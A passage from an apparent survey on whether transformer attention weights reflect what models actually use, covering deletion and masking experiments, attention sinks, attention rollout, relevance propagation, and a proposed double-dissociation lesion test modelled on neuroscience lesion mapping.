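A few individual heads did affect one task more than the other. In Gemma, adding head 15 of layer 16 to the lesion increased the loss of binding strength from 10.1% to 13.2%, but the loss on the direct question only from 4.5% to 4.8%. In Llama, adding head 14 of layer 11 increased the loss on the direct question from 31.1% to 43.5%, but the loss of binding strength only from 16.4% to 19.8%. We can't combine these heads into a double dissociation, because they belong to different models and we have little reason to make the universality assumption this would require. The Llama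 head also affected both tasks.

### Raising attention without improving prediction

If attention weights control how much a model uses a word, we might expect giving useful words more weight to help. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tests this with function words (here, articles, prepositions and punctuation). Its earlier experiments suggested that these words matter. For example, inserting commas at clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random content words. In the model OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested.

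They then added a constant to the score of every function word before the softmax, in all heads and layers:

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_j\right).$$

$B_j$ is $\delta$ if token $j$ is a function word and 0 otherwise. Setting $\delta = 2$ raised average attention to function words by 16% to 24%, but none of the four models improved overall. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA showed no significant benefit at any distance. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones, and the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA seemed to get worse.

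The paper concludes that function words contribute through what the model computes at their positions, not through how much attention they receive, but the experiment does not quite establish this. The researchers ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds. They also confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens away, whereas the lack of benefit matters most at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The result also leaves open whether reducing attention to these words would do harm. Information moves between positions only through attention, so some attention must be necessary, and training may already have set it at a useful level.

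In another test in the paper, models had to pick out one made-up name from four after a stretch of other text. At a distance of 80 tokens, average attention had fallen by 90% from its short-range level in the smaller LLaMA and by 82% in OPT-1.3B. LLaMA ranked the right name first in 58.5% of trials and OPT in 84.0%. The model that lost less attention did better, but the paper mistakenly presents this as the opposite of what attention would predict. Within each model, accuracy rose with distance while attention fell, which is better evidence against attention. Even that comparison is imperfect, since longer distances also moved the competing names further apart.

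### A time-series model whose weights pass a deletion test

Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, applied Serrano and Smith's method to a model that predicts a hospital patient's next measurements, such as heart rate or blood sodium. The model keeps the latest value and recent trend of each variable, and attention determines which variables it uses for each prediction. On a dataset with 37 variables, they deleted either the three largest or the three smallest attention weights, rescaled the rest, and compared the squared error before and after.

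Deleting the top three raised the average error by 0.0417, about 18 times the model's normal error of about 0.0023 on this dataset. Deleting the bottom three changed it by about −0.00001. The damage from deleting the top three varied widely between the predicted variables. The error grew about 130-fold for oxygen saturation and 19% for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

The design of the model probably explains much of the sharp contrast with the recurrent classifiers. It has one attention layer for the latest values and another for trends, and nothing mixes the variables before they reach either layer. Serrano and Smith also found attention weights most informative when no earlier stage had mixed the words.

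Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful, but their control makes the test too easy to pass. The smallest weights can be so close to zero that deleting them hardly changes the weighted sum, whatever the variables contain. The top three weights can make up about half of the total. In one of the paper's clinical examples, they are 0.22, 0.17 and 0.11, and deleting them would almost double every other weight. Some of the extra error may therefore come from overweighting the remaining variables rather than from losing the deleted ones. Deleting three random variables, or the three with the highest gradient ranking, would be a more demanding comparison.

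The researchers also selected a new top three for each prediction, so their test cannot show whether removing the variables that matter for predicting creatinine would harm predictions of lactate, or the reverse.

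## Why an attention weight and its causal effect can differ

In the deletion experiments, attention weights were most informative when the network did little processing of its inputs before the attention layer. Transformers are a harder case because they stack dozens of attention layers with other processing in between. Several features of this design can make an edge's weight differ from the effect of cutting it. Most make the weight look too important, but one can make an important edge look dispensable.

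### Heavy weights on short vectors

An attention head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's attention weight, so a token with a large weight can contribute very little if its vector is short. Suppose a head gives token A a weight of 0.9 and token B a weight of 0.1. After multiplication by $W_O$, A's value vector has a length of 0.05 and B's has a length of 2. A then contributes 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, more than four times as much, even though A would look much brighter on a heatmap of the weights.

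Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the whole product instead:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert .$$

Feucht and colleagues used a similar correction when they compared where heads attend with what they copy.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that the separator marker after each paragraph in BERT's input receives very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. Vector length explains this, because the more weight a head gave to a separator, the shorter the separator's vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). Commas and periods showed a weaker version of this pattern (−0.25), and for ordinary tokens weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter vectors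 than rare ones, but not smaller weights. Raw weights therefore overstate how much separators, punctuation and common words contribute.

Length is still a crude measure of causal effect. Two vectors of equal length cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long vector may point in a direction that doesn't affect later layers.

### Attention sinks

In models that write from left to right, the token with the heavy weight and the short vector is usually the first one in the text, often a marker that opens every text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that about 46% of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave the first token an average weight above 0.8. In the version with 405 billion parameters, about 78% did.

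The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which forces a head's weights to sum to 1 even when the head has no useful information to move. The head can then put its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds little to the head's output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the first token's value vector was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

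Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require an attention sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Suppose a single-layer model put substantial weight on ordinary tokens at positions where it must output zero. Those tokens would need value vectors close to zero, but then the model could not output their average at the trigger. An accurate single-layer model must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. For models with more layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink occurs at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also showed that attention without the sum-to-1 constraint can solve the task with no sink.

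Barbero and colleagues describe a second benefit, compatible with the first. Repeated attention tends to blend the vectors at different positions until they become too similar, and heads that attend to a sink blend them less. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions without the opening marker.

It would be easy to conclude that an edge to a sink does nothing. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what is wrong with this. If the sink $s$ has a value vector of almost zero, the head's output is

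$$o_i \approx (1 - \alpha_{is})\, W_O \sum_{j \neq s} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} v_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{is}} .$$

Because attention weights sum to 1, the weight on the sink determines how much the head moves from all other tokens. Suppose token A in the example above is a sink. Subtracting A's term from the head's output removes a contribution of only 0.045. But masking the edge before the softmax raises B's weight from 0.1 to 1, and B's contribution from 0.2 to 2. Both operations count as cutting the edge, but the head appears to depend on it only under the second.

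Experiments on real models show the same contrast. Fu and colleagues report that zeroing the first token's value vector barely reduces performance. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested both lesions in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. For sinks with short value vectors, zeroing the value had little effect, but removing the attention to the sink was disruptive. They also found a second kind of sink, which looks similar on an attention map but has value vectors of ordinary length and sends the same content to many positions at once. Removing what these sinks contribute did have an effect.

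Removing the sink token from the input can greatly increase a model's loss. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on text that always began with an opening marker. When they removed the marker, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 and the sink vanished. Part of this increase may come from the unfamiliar input, since these models had never seen text without the marker. Models that had not learned to rely on a fixed marker formed a sink on whichever token came first, and their loss hardly changed without the marker.

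Removing the heads that attend to the sink is much safer. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from three models. Removing those with the heaviest weights on the first token left scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, close to normal. Pruning 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B by this criterion lowered its average accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.641. But multiple-choice accuracy can understate the damage. Pruning 25% of Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy from 0.673 to 0.631 and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.71 to 20.55.

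A heavy sink weight is also not a reliable sign that a head is dispensable. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing some sink heads from models that handle several media improved performance, while removing others with similar sink weights made it worse.

The effect of removing an attention weight depends on where the freed weight goes, too. In models that process images and text, some unimportant image patches also act as sinks. According to *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026), removing these sinks in four models sent weight back to a sink in the text and barely changed the output, but removing them in another model, Gemma-4, did change it.

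### Positions that hold several words

A heatmap labels each position with the word the model read there. This is accurate only in the first layer, because each attention stage adds information from other positions to each position's vector. In the upper layers, a heavy weight on "cabinets" may mostly bring in information about "key". The heatmap then overstates the importance of "cabinets" and understates the importance of "key".

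Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, demonstrated this with a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". They measured each word's importance with a variant of leave-one-out, replacing the word with an unknown-word token, and compared the resulting scores with the attention weights in each layer.

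To correct for mixing, they proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back to the input. Let $\alpha^{(\ell)}$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, and let $I$ be the identity matrix, which stands for what each position keeps of its own vector. Then

$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)} R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I,$$

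and the entries of $R^{(\ell)}$ estimate how much of each input word has reached each position by layer $\ell$.

Suppose that in layer 1, position 2 gives 0.8 of its weight to position 1 and 0.2 to itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. After averaging with $I$, position 2 is 40% word 1 and 60% word 2. In layer 2, position 3 gives all its weight to position 2. A heatmap of layer 2 would show no weight from position 3 to position 1, but rollout attributes 50% of position 3 to word 3, 30% to word 2 and 20% to word 1.

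The rank correlations with the word-replacement scores were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw weights were a good guide in the first layer and almost useless in the middle ones, whereas rollout improved with depth.

Rollout did much worse on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. When Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods with gradients on a sentiment task, the correlation in the last layer was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights. One reason is that rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward stages, and assumes that each position keeps half of its own vector. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats its results as statements about the attention matrices and not about the exact vectors in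 the network. *AtMan* (2023) points out that rollout also gives the same result for every output it is used to explain.

Sinks make rollout especially unreliable in models that write from left to right. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favour early tokens in these models, because every position can attend to them. If every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.8 in each layer, then by the formula each layer moves 40% of the remaining share to the first token. None of it returns, because the first position can attend only to itself. After ten layers, all the other tokens together hold $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, so rollout would attribute almost everything to the first token, which typically contributes the least.

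### Weight that moves when an edge is cut

Masking an edge to an attention sink can exaggerate the edge's importance, because the freed weight goes to tokens that contribute more to the output. Masking can also hide an edge's importance if the freed weight goes to a token that carries the same information.

Suppose three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 2 and 0, which give weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first two tokens both carry the information the model needs, so their values are 1, and the third token's value is 0. The head's output is about 0.94. Masking only the first token raises the second token's weight to 0.88, so the output falls by only 0.06. Masking only the second has the same effect. But masking both reduces the output to 0, a fall of 0.94, more than eight times the sum of the separate effects.

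Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, call this attention self-repair. Unlike the self-repair by later components, it happens inside a single head and follows directly from the softmax. It also affects gradients. If $a_j$ is the score for position $j$ before the softmax, $z$ is the logit of the model's answer and $g_k$ is how fast $z$ rises with the weight on position $k$, their formula simplifies to

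$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = \alpha_j \,(g_j - \bar{g}), \qquad \bar{g} = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k .$$

When all the heavily weighted tokens carry the same information, each $g_j$ is close to the average $\bar{g}$, so the gradient is close to zero even when the weight is large.

Edin and colleagues looked for this effect in language models by selecting cases where at least two positions contributed substantially through the same head. They removed the two highest scores separately and then together, and estimated the effects without rerunning the later layers, so that other components could not compensate. In Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking task, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and they report similar results for other models and datasets. Because they selected only cases where several positions mattered, the experiment does not show how often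 redistribution hides an edge's importance in general.

Their remedy, GIM, keeps the model's normal predictions but computes gradients as if the softmax were flatter, so the two terms in the bracket cancel less. It also changes how gradients pass through the model's rescaling steps and multiplications. On most combinations of model and dataset, GIM ranked words more faithfully than five other gradient methods, judged by what happened when the researchers removed the highest- or lowest-ranked words. They could not establish that the flatter softmax helped by correcting for redistribution, and the flatter softmax sometimes made the rankings worse in Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

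Edin and colleagues use an analogy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to defend crediting both tokens. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. The prisoner would still have died if one of them had not fired, but both soldiers are responsible. Edin and colleagues would not credit a component that starts contributing only after a lesion, just as nobody would say that Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who was assassinated in Sarajevo, died of a cancer he might have developed had he lived.

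This argument shows a gap in defining use as counterfactual dependence. In the three-token example, the output hardly depends on either informative token alone, but it depends entirely on the pair. The two weights of 0.47 accurately describe what the head drew from each token, while lesioning only one token misleadingly suggests that the head hardly used it.

### Signals that later layers ignore or cancel

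Even a heavy weight on a long vector has no effect on the answer if nothing later responds to that vector. Later components can also counteract it. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 2 and a later component responds by lowering it by 2, cutting the edge removes both changes and leaves the answer unchanged. Edin and colleagues note that several researchers have found attention heads that suppress signals from earlier layers in this way. In such cases, both the attention weight and the length of the vector overstate the edge's effect.

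One correction multiplies each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, start from the approximation

$$z \approx \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij} \frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

for the weights in one head. A weight of 0.6 with a sensitivity of 0.1 then counts for 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 with a sensitivity of 3 counts for 0.6. The sensitivity takes account of what the later layers do, but only for small changes, and cutting an edge is a large one. Eggen and colleagues also set negative sensitivities to zero to focus on what supports the answer. This removes the edges that work against the answer, even though the knockout experiments with irrelevant images showed that such edges can cause errors.

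Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, keep the negative contributions. They calculate how many logits each position's vector adds to or subtracts from a possible next token through each attention stage. They then trace these amounts back to the input words using rollout, with contributions in place of raw attention weights. They illustrate the method with "Once upon a", which a model should continue with "time". Suppose two positions in one layer contribute 10 and 4 logits to "time", and "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's. "Upon" then receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits.

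In "A report about the Impressionists has", the method attributed GPT-2 small's higher score for "has" than for "have" mainly to "report", which determines the verb's form. Across several grammar datasets, it picked out such words more reliably than gradients or erasing words did. This is stronger evidence that the explanations are plausible than that they are faithful, because the researchers used rules of grammar to decide which words should matter. The method also counts only what attention adds directly to the logits, so it can miss a word whose information affects the answer only after a feed-forward stage has processed it.

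### Treating the weights as constants

Changing a word can alter a head's output by changing the value vector at that position or by changing where the head attends. A method that traces an output back to the input therefore needs a rule for how much credit to pass through the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that use different rules. LRP starts with the output score and divides it among the components of each layer in turn until it reaches the input words.

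AttnLRP gives half the credit to the weights and half to the value vectors, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and passes all the credit through the value vectors. You and colleagues tested both on BERT with two sets of film reviews, and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with leave-one-out:

| Method | SST (sentences) | IMDB (full reviews) |
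|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Treating the attention weights as constants helped a lot on single sentences but hardly at all on full reviews. When You and colleagues did this in only some layers, it helped most in the middle and later ones.

The credit AttnLRP gives a word may differ from the effect of removing that word for two reasons. First, if all the scores are equal, the softmax still produces equal positive weights, so AttnLRP spreads credit over words that may not matter. Second, AttnLRP relies on the slope of the softmax at its current scores, which can be a poor guide to the large change caused by removing a word.

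Splitting credit among values that a network multiplies together is also somewhat arbitrary. You et al. give the example of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, halving the credit at each step gives 2, 3 and 4 credits of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the credits are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number a credit of 24 in both cases, because replacing any of them with zero makes the product zero.

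The results do not show that ignoring changes in the weights is always better. You et al. tested only one transformer, and when they judged the methods by removing words in ranked order, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST. Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. You et al. suggest that the gain was smaller on IMDB because longer texts contain more correlated features. If two sentences express the same opinion, leave-one-out may give both a low score, and a method that correctly credited both would then agree poorly with it.

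## A double-dissociation test for attention weights

Leave-one-out is a better standard when a prompt states each fact only once, so a test of attention weights should start from prompts like that. Here is an example with invented numbers. A language model reads "Anna lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Lima." and then either question 1, which asks where Anna lives, or question 2, which asks where Ben lives. A researcher has used a separate batch of similar prompts to pick three attention heads whose weights follow the question. From the last position, where the model produces its answer, these heads give "Oslo" an average weight of 0.6 and "Lima" 0.1 under question 1, and the reverse under question 2. The researcher cuts the edges to each city under each question and records which answers get worse.

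### The two-by-two table

The researcher cuts an edge by subtracting its term from the head's output. Masking the edge to "Oslo" before the softmax instead would raise the weight on "Lima" under question 1 from 0.1 to 0.25, giving the model more of the wrong answer.

The loss is the fall in the log-probability of the right city. Averaged over several hundred prompts with different names and cities, the losses might be:

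| Edges cut in the three heads | Question 1 (Anna) | Question 2 (Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| To "Oslo" (A) | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| To "Lima" (B) | 0.1 | 1.5 |

A loss of 1.8 means that the right answer is about a sixth as probable as before. Write $L_{A1}$ for the loss on question 1 after cutting the edges to fact A, and so on. A double dissociation in the strict sense requires

$$L_{A1} > L_{B1} \quad \text{and} \quad L_{B2} > L_{A2}.$$

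The two small losses should also stay below a limit fixed in advance, say 0.3. Otherwise "spared" only means "less impaired".

The interaction term condenses the table into one number:

$$I = (L_{A1} - L_{A2}) - (L_{B1} - L_{B2}) = 1.6 - (-1.4) = 3.0 .$$

The interaction is convenient for comparing the main lesions with control lesions, but it can't replace the two inequalities. If cutting the edges to "Oslo" gave losses of 3.0 and 0.9 on the two questions, and cutting the edges to "Lima" gave 0.8 and 0.6, the interaction would be 1.9. But the "Oslo" lesion would be worse for both questions, so the result could be a resource artefact.

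The losses come from different prompts with different right answers, so they share no term, unlike the comprehension and production scores that Saldaña Ulloa withdrew.

Unlike in a clinical double dissociation, both lesions are in the same three heads. Removing those heads would probably impair the model's answers to both questions. A single mechanism for looking up facts would produce the same crossover if its weights moved from one city to the other, so the crossover is not evidence that the model has separate parts for Anna and Ben. This does not weaken the test, because the claim being tested is about the weights, not about separate routes like those Feucht and colleagues looked for.

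### Making it a test of the weights

The table alone does not show that the weights in the heatmap are informative. The model can learn where Anna lives only from the first sentence, so any lesion that blocks enough of the information from "Oslo" should harm performance on question 1, even if the weights are uninformative.

The two small losses also follow partly from arithmetic. The question comes after the facts and cannot affect earlier positions, so the value vector at "Oslo" is the same under both questions and only the weight on it changes. That weight is a sixth as large under question 2 as under question 1, so cutting the edge removes a sixth as much. A small loss under question 2 is therefore close to guaranteed, and most of the evidence comes from the two large losses, either of which could have been near zero.

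What makes this a test of the weights is a prediction about many edges at once: the damage from cutting an edge should follow the ranking by weight better than it follows a ranking by position, by the size of the value vector or by chance. For one of the three heads under question 1, the invented figures might be:

| Edge to | Weight | Length of $W_O v_j$ | Weight × length | Loss when cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
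| Opening marker | 0.17 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.00 |
| "Anna" | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.096 | 0.09 |
| "Oslo" | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.70 |
| "Ben" | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.03 |
| "Lima" | 0.07 | 1.2 | 0.084 | 0.05 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well each ranking matches the losses:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_k d_k^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_k$ is the difference between an edge's two ranks and $n$ is the number of edges. The weights score 0.4, vector length scores 0.5, and position (latest word first) scores 0.2. So the weights pick out the most important edge but lose the contest overall. The opening marker, an attention sink, is entirely to blame: without it, the weights rank the other four edges perfectly. Weight times length ranks all five perfectly. A researcher may leave sinks out, but only by deciding this beforehand and claiming less, namely that weights rank the ordinary words.

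Five edges are too few, since a random order would match the losses perfectly once in 120 tries. In practice, the researcher would pool edges from many prompts and heads, then shuffle the losses thousands of times to estimate how closely the orders would match by chance.

Position is an especially likely confound. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how small Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the 14-million-parameter model, head 2 of layer 3 follows position, but on these phrases it looks like a head for working out meaning because it gives the word before "lamb" an average weight of 0.76. When the researchers inserted words to make "friendly sort of lamb", head 2 attended mainly to "of", while head 1 in the same layer still attended to the informative word. On the original phrases, ranking by weight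 and ranking by position give the same prediction for head 2, so a lesion study limited to those phrases could not distinguish between them.

A trained combination of weights is another competitor. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* describes averaging each head's weights between a stretch of text and an image region. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this gives 1,152 numbers, which an estimator uses to predict the effect of blocking attention to the region. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also trained a combination of heads. If such a combination predicts best on new prompts, the result supports the combination, and someone looking at one head's weights would still not know how to interpret them.

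### Control lesions

Cutting any three edges might harm the answer, so the researcher also needs to cut edges that should not matter. The obvious control is to cut the same number of randomly chosen edges in the same layers. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a similar control for lesions to a model's parameters. It spreads each lesion proportionally across layers and component types, so that damage to one critical layer could not explain the result, and compares the lesion with random removal to account for the harm that any removal causes.

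Light edges carry little, so cutting equal numbers of light and heavy edges does unequal damage. A fairer test compares cutting one edge of weight 0.6 to "Oslo" with cutting twelve edges of weight 0.05 to "Oslo" in other heads of the same layer, adjusted so that the combined vectors removed have equal length. If cutting the twelve light edges does as much harm as cutting the heavy one, the model draws on "Oslo" through many light edges, and the heatmaps of the three chosen heads show only part of what it uses.

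The opposite check is to cut heavy edges to uninformative tokens, such as full stops. If this harms the answer as much as cutting the edges to the right city, the main result reflects the disturbance from removing any heavy edge. If masking these edges does harm but subtracting them does not, the harm probably comes from the softmax moving their weight to other tokens.

The researcher also has to match the two main lesions for overall severity, and a third question can help check this. After the same two sentences, the researcher asks for the capital of Japan. The heads may give both cities little weight for this question, so the researcher subtracts vectors as large as those removed in the main test. If one lesion lowers the probability of "Tokyo" much more than the other, the lesions differ in general severity, and the researcher has to correct the two-by-two table or make new lesions.

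Joint lesions show whether the edges compensate for one another. If cutting the edge to "Oslo" causes losses of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 when done in each of the three heads separately, and 1.8 when done in all three together, the contributions add up. Losses near zero for each head alone but 1.8 for all three would indicate that the edges compensate for one another. Rivière and Trott removed their two heads' attention patterns both separately and together. When they removed each pattern separately, head 1 mattered earlier in training and head 2 later. Removing both lowered performance more consistently throughout training.

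Rivière and Trott also show why layer-matched controls are useful. They measured how much of the variation in people's judgements of word meaning the model's vectors could explain. This share reached 0.15 in the intact 14-million-parameter model. Setting the query and key matrices of heads 1 and 2 in layer 3 to zero, which makes their attention weights uniform, lowered the share by 0.03 more than doing the same to two other heads in that layer. In a 410-million-parameter model, the difference averaged only 0.001 across layers, and there was no difference in the best-performing layer. The larger model has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the smaller one, so other heads may have served the same function. The study also had no second task, so it could not show a dissociation. The same heads might be just as necessary for an unambiguous phrase such as "marinated pork".

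A researcher who picks separate heads for each question, instead of reusing the same three, should check how much the two sets overlap. Two random sets of sizes $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ from $N$ heads share $|L_1||L_2|/N$ heads on average, so two sets of 40 from 1,024 heads would share between one and two on average. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the sets of heads whose removal produced Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared 517 heads over 13 pairs of lesions, compared with 165 expected by chance. Lesions that overlap this much are a poor basis for a double dissociation, even if their effects differ.

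Finally, the researcher should repeat the test over prompts and over training runs. Changing the names, cities and wording checks whether the result depends on one template. The researcher should also search for the heads again in each new training run, because their location can change. Rivière and Trott examined nine runs of the 14-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. In about half, the head that attended most to the informative word was in layer 3, and in the rest it was in layer 4.

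### Null references from human lesion-network mapping

In 2026, neuroscientists disagreed about what to compare lesions with. Damage in different places can cause the same symptom, and lesion-network mapping tries to find a brain network that those places have in common. For each patient, researchers use scans of perhaps 1,000 healthy people to find regions whose activity normally varies with activity at the damaged spot. They then combine the maps across patients.

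Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that published networks for addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and many other conditions looked much the same. They showed that the standard procedure boils down to

$$\text{map} = \sum_s m_s C,$$

where $m_s$ marks the damaged regions of patient $s$ and $C$ is the table of normal connections between all regions. Every study uses much the same $C$. If the lesions are scattered widely, the sum takes rows from all over the table and approaches the total of all its rows, whatever the patients' symptoms were. Shuffling the lesions at random around the brain gave maps that correlated with the originals at 0.73 to 0.95 in several cases. Of 78 maps with available lesion data, 70 did not differ significantly from maps of random lesions, even by a lenient standard.

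Averaged heatmaps are open to the same objection. The average weights of any large, scattered set of heads will be close to the model's general attention pattern, in which the first token usually gets a high weight. Two sets of heads chosen for different tasks could therefore have similar heatmaps, and neither would reveal much about its task. To test whether the choice of heads mattered, the researcher can draw 10,000 random sets of three heads from the same layers and run the full two-by-two test on each. If 40 of them produce an interaction of 3.0 or more, a random set has about a 0.4% chance of doing so.

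Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, built a reference of this kind for brain lesions. They moved each set of lesions to random places 10,000 times, keeping the lesions' size, shape and overlap the same. The networks for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering still stood out, but those for migraine, a mixture of lesions from ten conditions and synthetic lesions did not. The mixture and the synthetic lesions were useful because they should fail the test. An attention study needs such cases too, for example prompts with the names shuffled so that neither sentence answers the question.

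Van den Heuvel and colleagues doubt that any null reference can fix the method, because random lesions already give nearly the same map as real ones. Cui and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for some symptoms, though their failure to confirm the migraine network supports part of the criticism. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method, also defended it, replying that their own studies already deal with the similarity by testing each map's specificity against other lesions (Askham, 2026, *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*). Van den Heuvel was not persuaded that further tests could solve a problem built into the mathematics.

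The choice of comparison matters as much as the number of random repeats. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared 21 cases both with 97 lesions that had not caused somatic symptoms and with random locations of the same size. Cui and colleagues argue that a large pool of unrelated conditions is close to a random scatter of lesions, so a difference from that pool shows only what they call broad specificity. For selective specificity, they compare closely related conditions, such as being unaware after brain damage that one cannot move and being unaware that one cannot see. When they removed what the networks for these two conditions had in common, mainly motor regions remained for the first and visual regions for the second.

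The comparison between questions 1 and 2 is selective because they differ only in a name. Comparing question 1 with a sum such as 17 + 25 would be much weaker, because heads used for any question about where people live would look specific to Anna.

### A third factor

A single process could still explain even a clean crossover that beats every random set. Chatham and Badre (2014), in *How to test cognitive theory with fMRI*, illustrate this with a brain-imaging experiment on planning puzzles. A region of the left prefrontal cortex responded more to one kind of difficulty, and its counterpart on the right responded more to another. But both kinds of difficulty might simply make people think further ahead, one by a few moves and the other by many. If the left region is most active for short look-ahead and the right region for long, how far ahead people think explains the whole pattern.

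In the example with Anna and Ben, the single quantity could be distance. Anna's sentence comes first, so question 1 requires the model to use a more distant word than question 2 does. Perhaps distant edges matter for question 1 and near edges for question 2, regardless of the names.

Chatham and Badre's remedy is to vary the two demands independently, which turns the two-by-two design into a two-by-two-by-two. The researcher asks about neither person, only Ben, only Anna, or both, and makes each lesion under each question:

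| Question about | Edges to "Oslo" cut | Edges to "Lima" cut |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Anna | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1.7 | 1.4 |

A single-process account has to place the four questions on one scale. If the demands are additive, "neither" is at the bottom and "both" at the top, as in the table. Moving up this scale, the loss from cutting the edges to "Lima" rises, falls and rises again. Chatham and Badre consider such a double reversal so unlikely that it makes a single-process explanation practically untenable.

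But the demands may not be additive. If the quantity is the average distance the model has to look back, a question about both people belongs between the question about Ben and the question about Anna. In that order, the losses for "Lima" are 0.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.1, which rise and fall only once, and the losses for "Oslo" never fall. Distance could therefore still explain the results in the larger design. Swapping the sentences so that Ben's comes first can rule it out. If question 1 still depends on the edges to "Oslo", which are now the near ones, distance cannot be the explanation.

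Graded lesions add a further constraint. The researcher scales an edge's weight down in steps, rather than cutting the edge completely, and plots the loss. Chatham and Badre warn that with three evenly spaced steps, the middle one has no influence on the slope of a fitted line. Losses of 0, 0.1 and 1.8 give the same slope as losses of 0, 1.7 and 1.8, although the first pattern suggests a backup that eventually fails and the second suggests an edge that the model needs at close to full strength. Researchers can avoid this problem by using more steps and examining the curve itself.

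### What each outcome would support

The four losses could come out in several ways:

| "Oslo" cut, question 1 | "Lima" cut, question 1 | "Oslo" cut, question 2 | "Lima" cut, question 2 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
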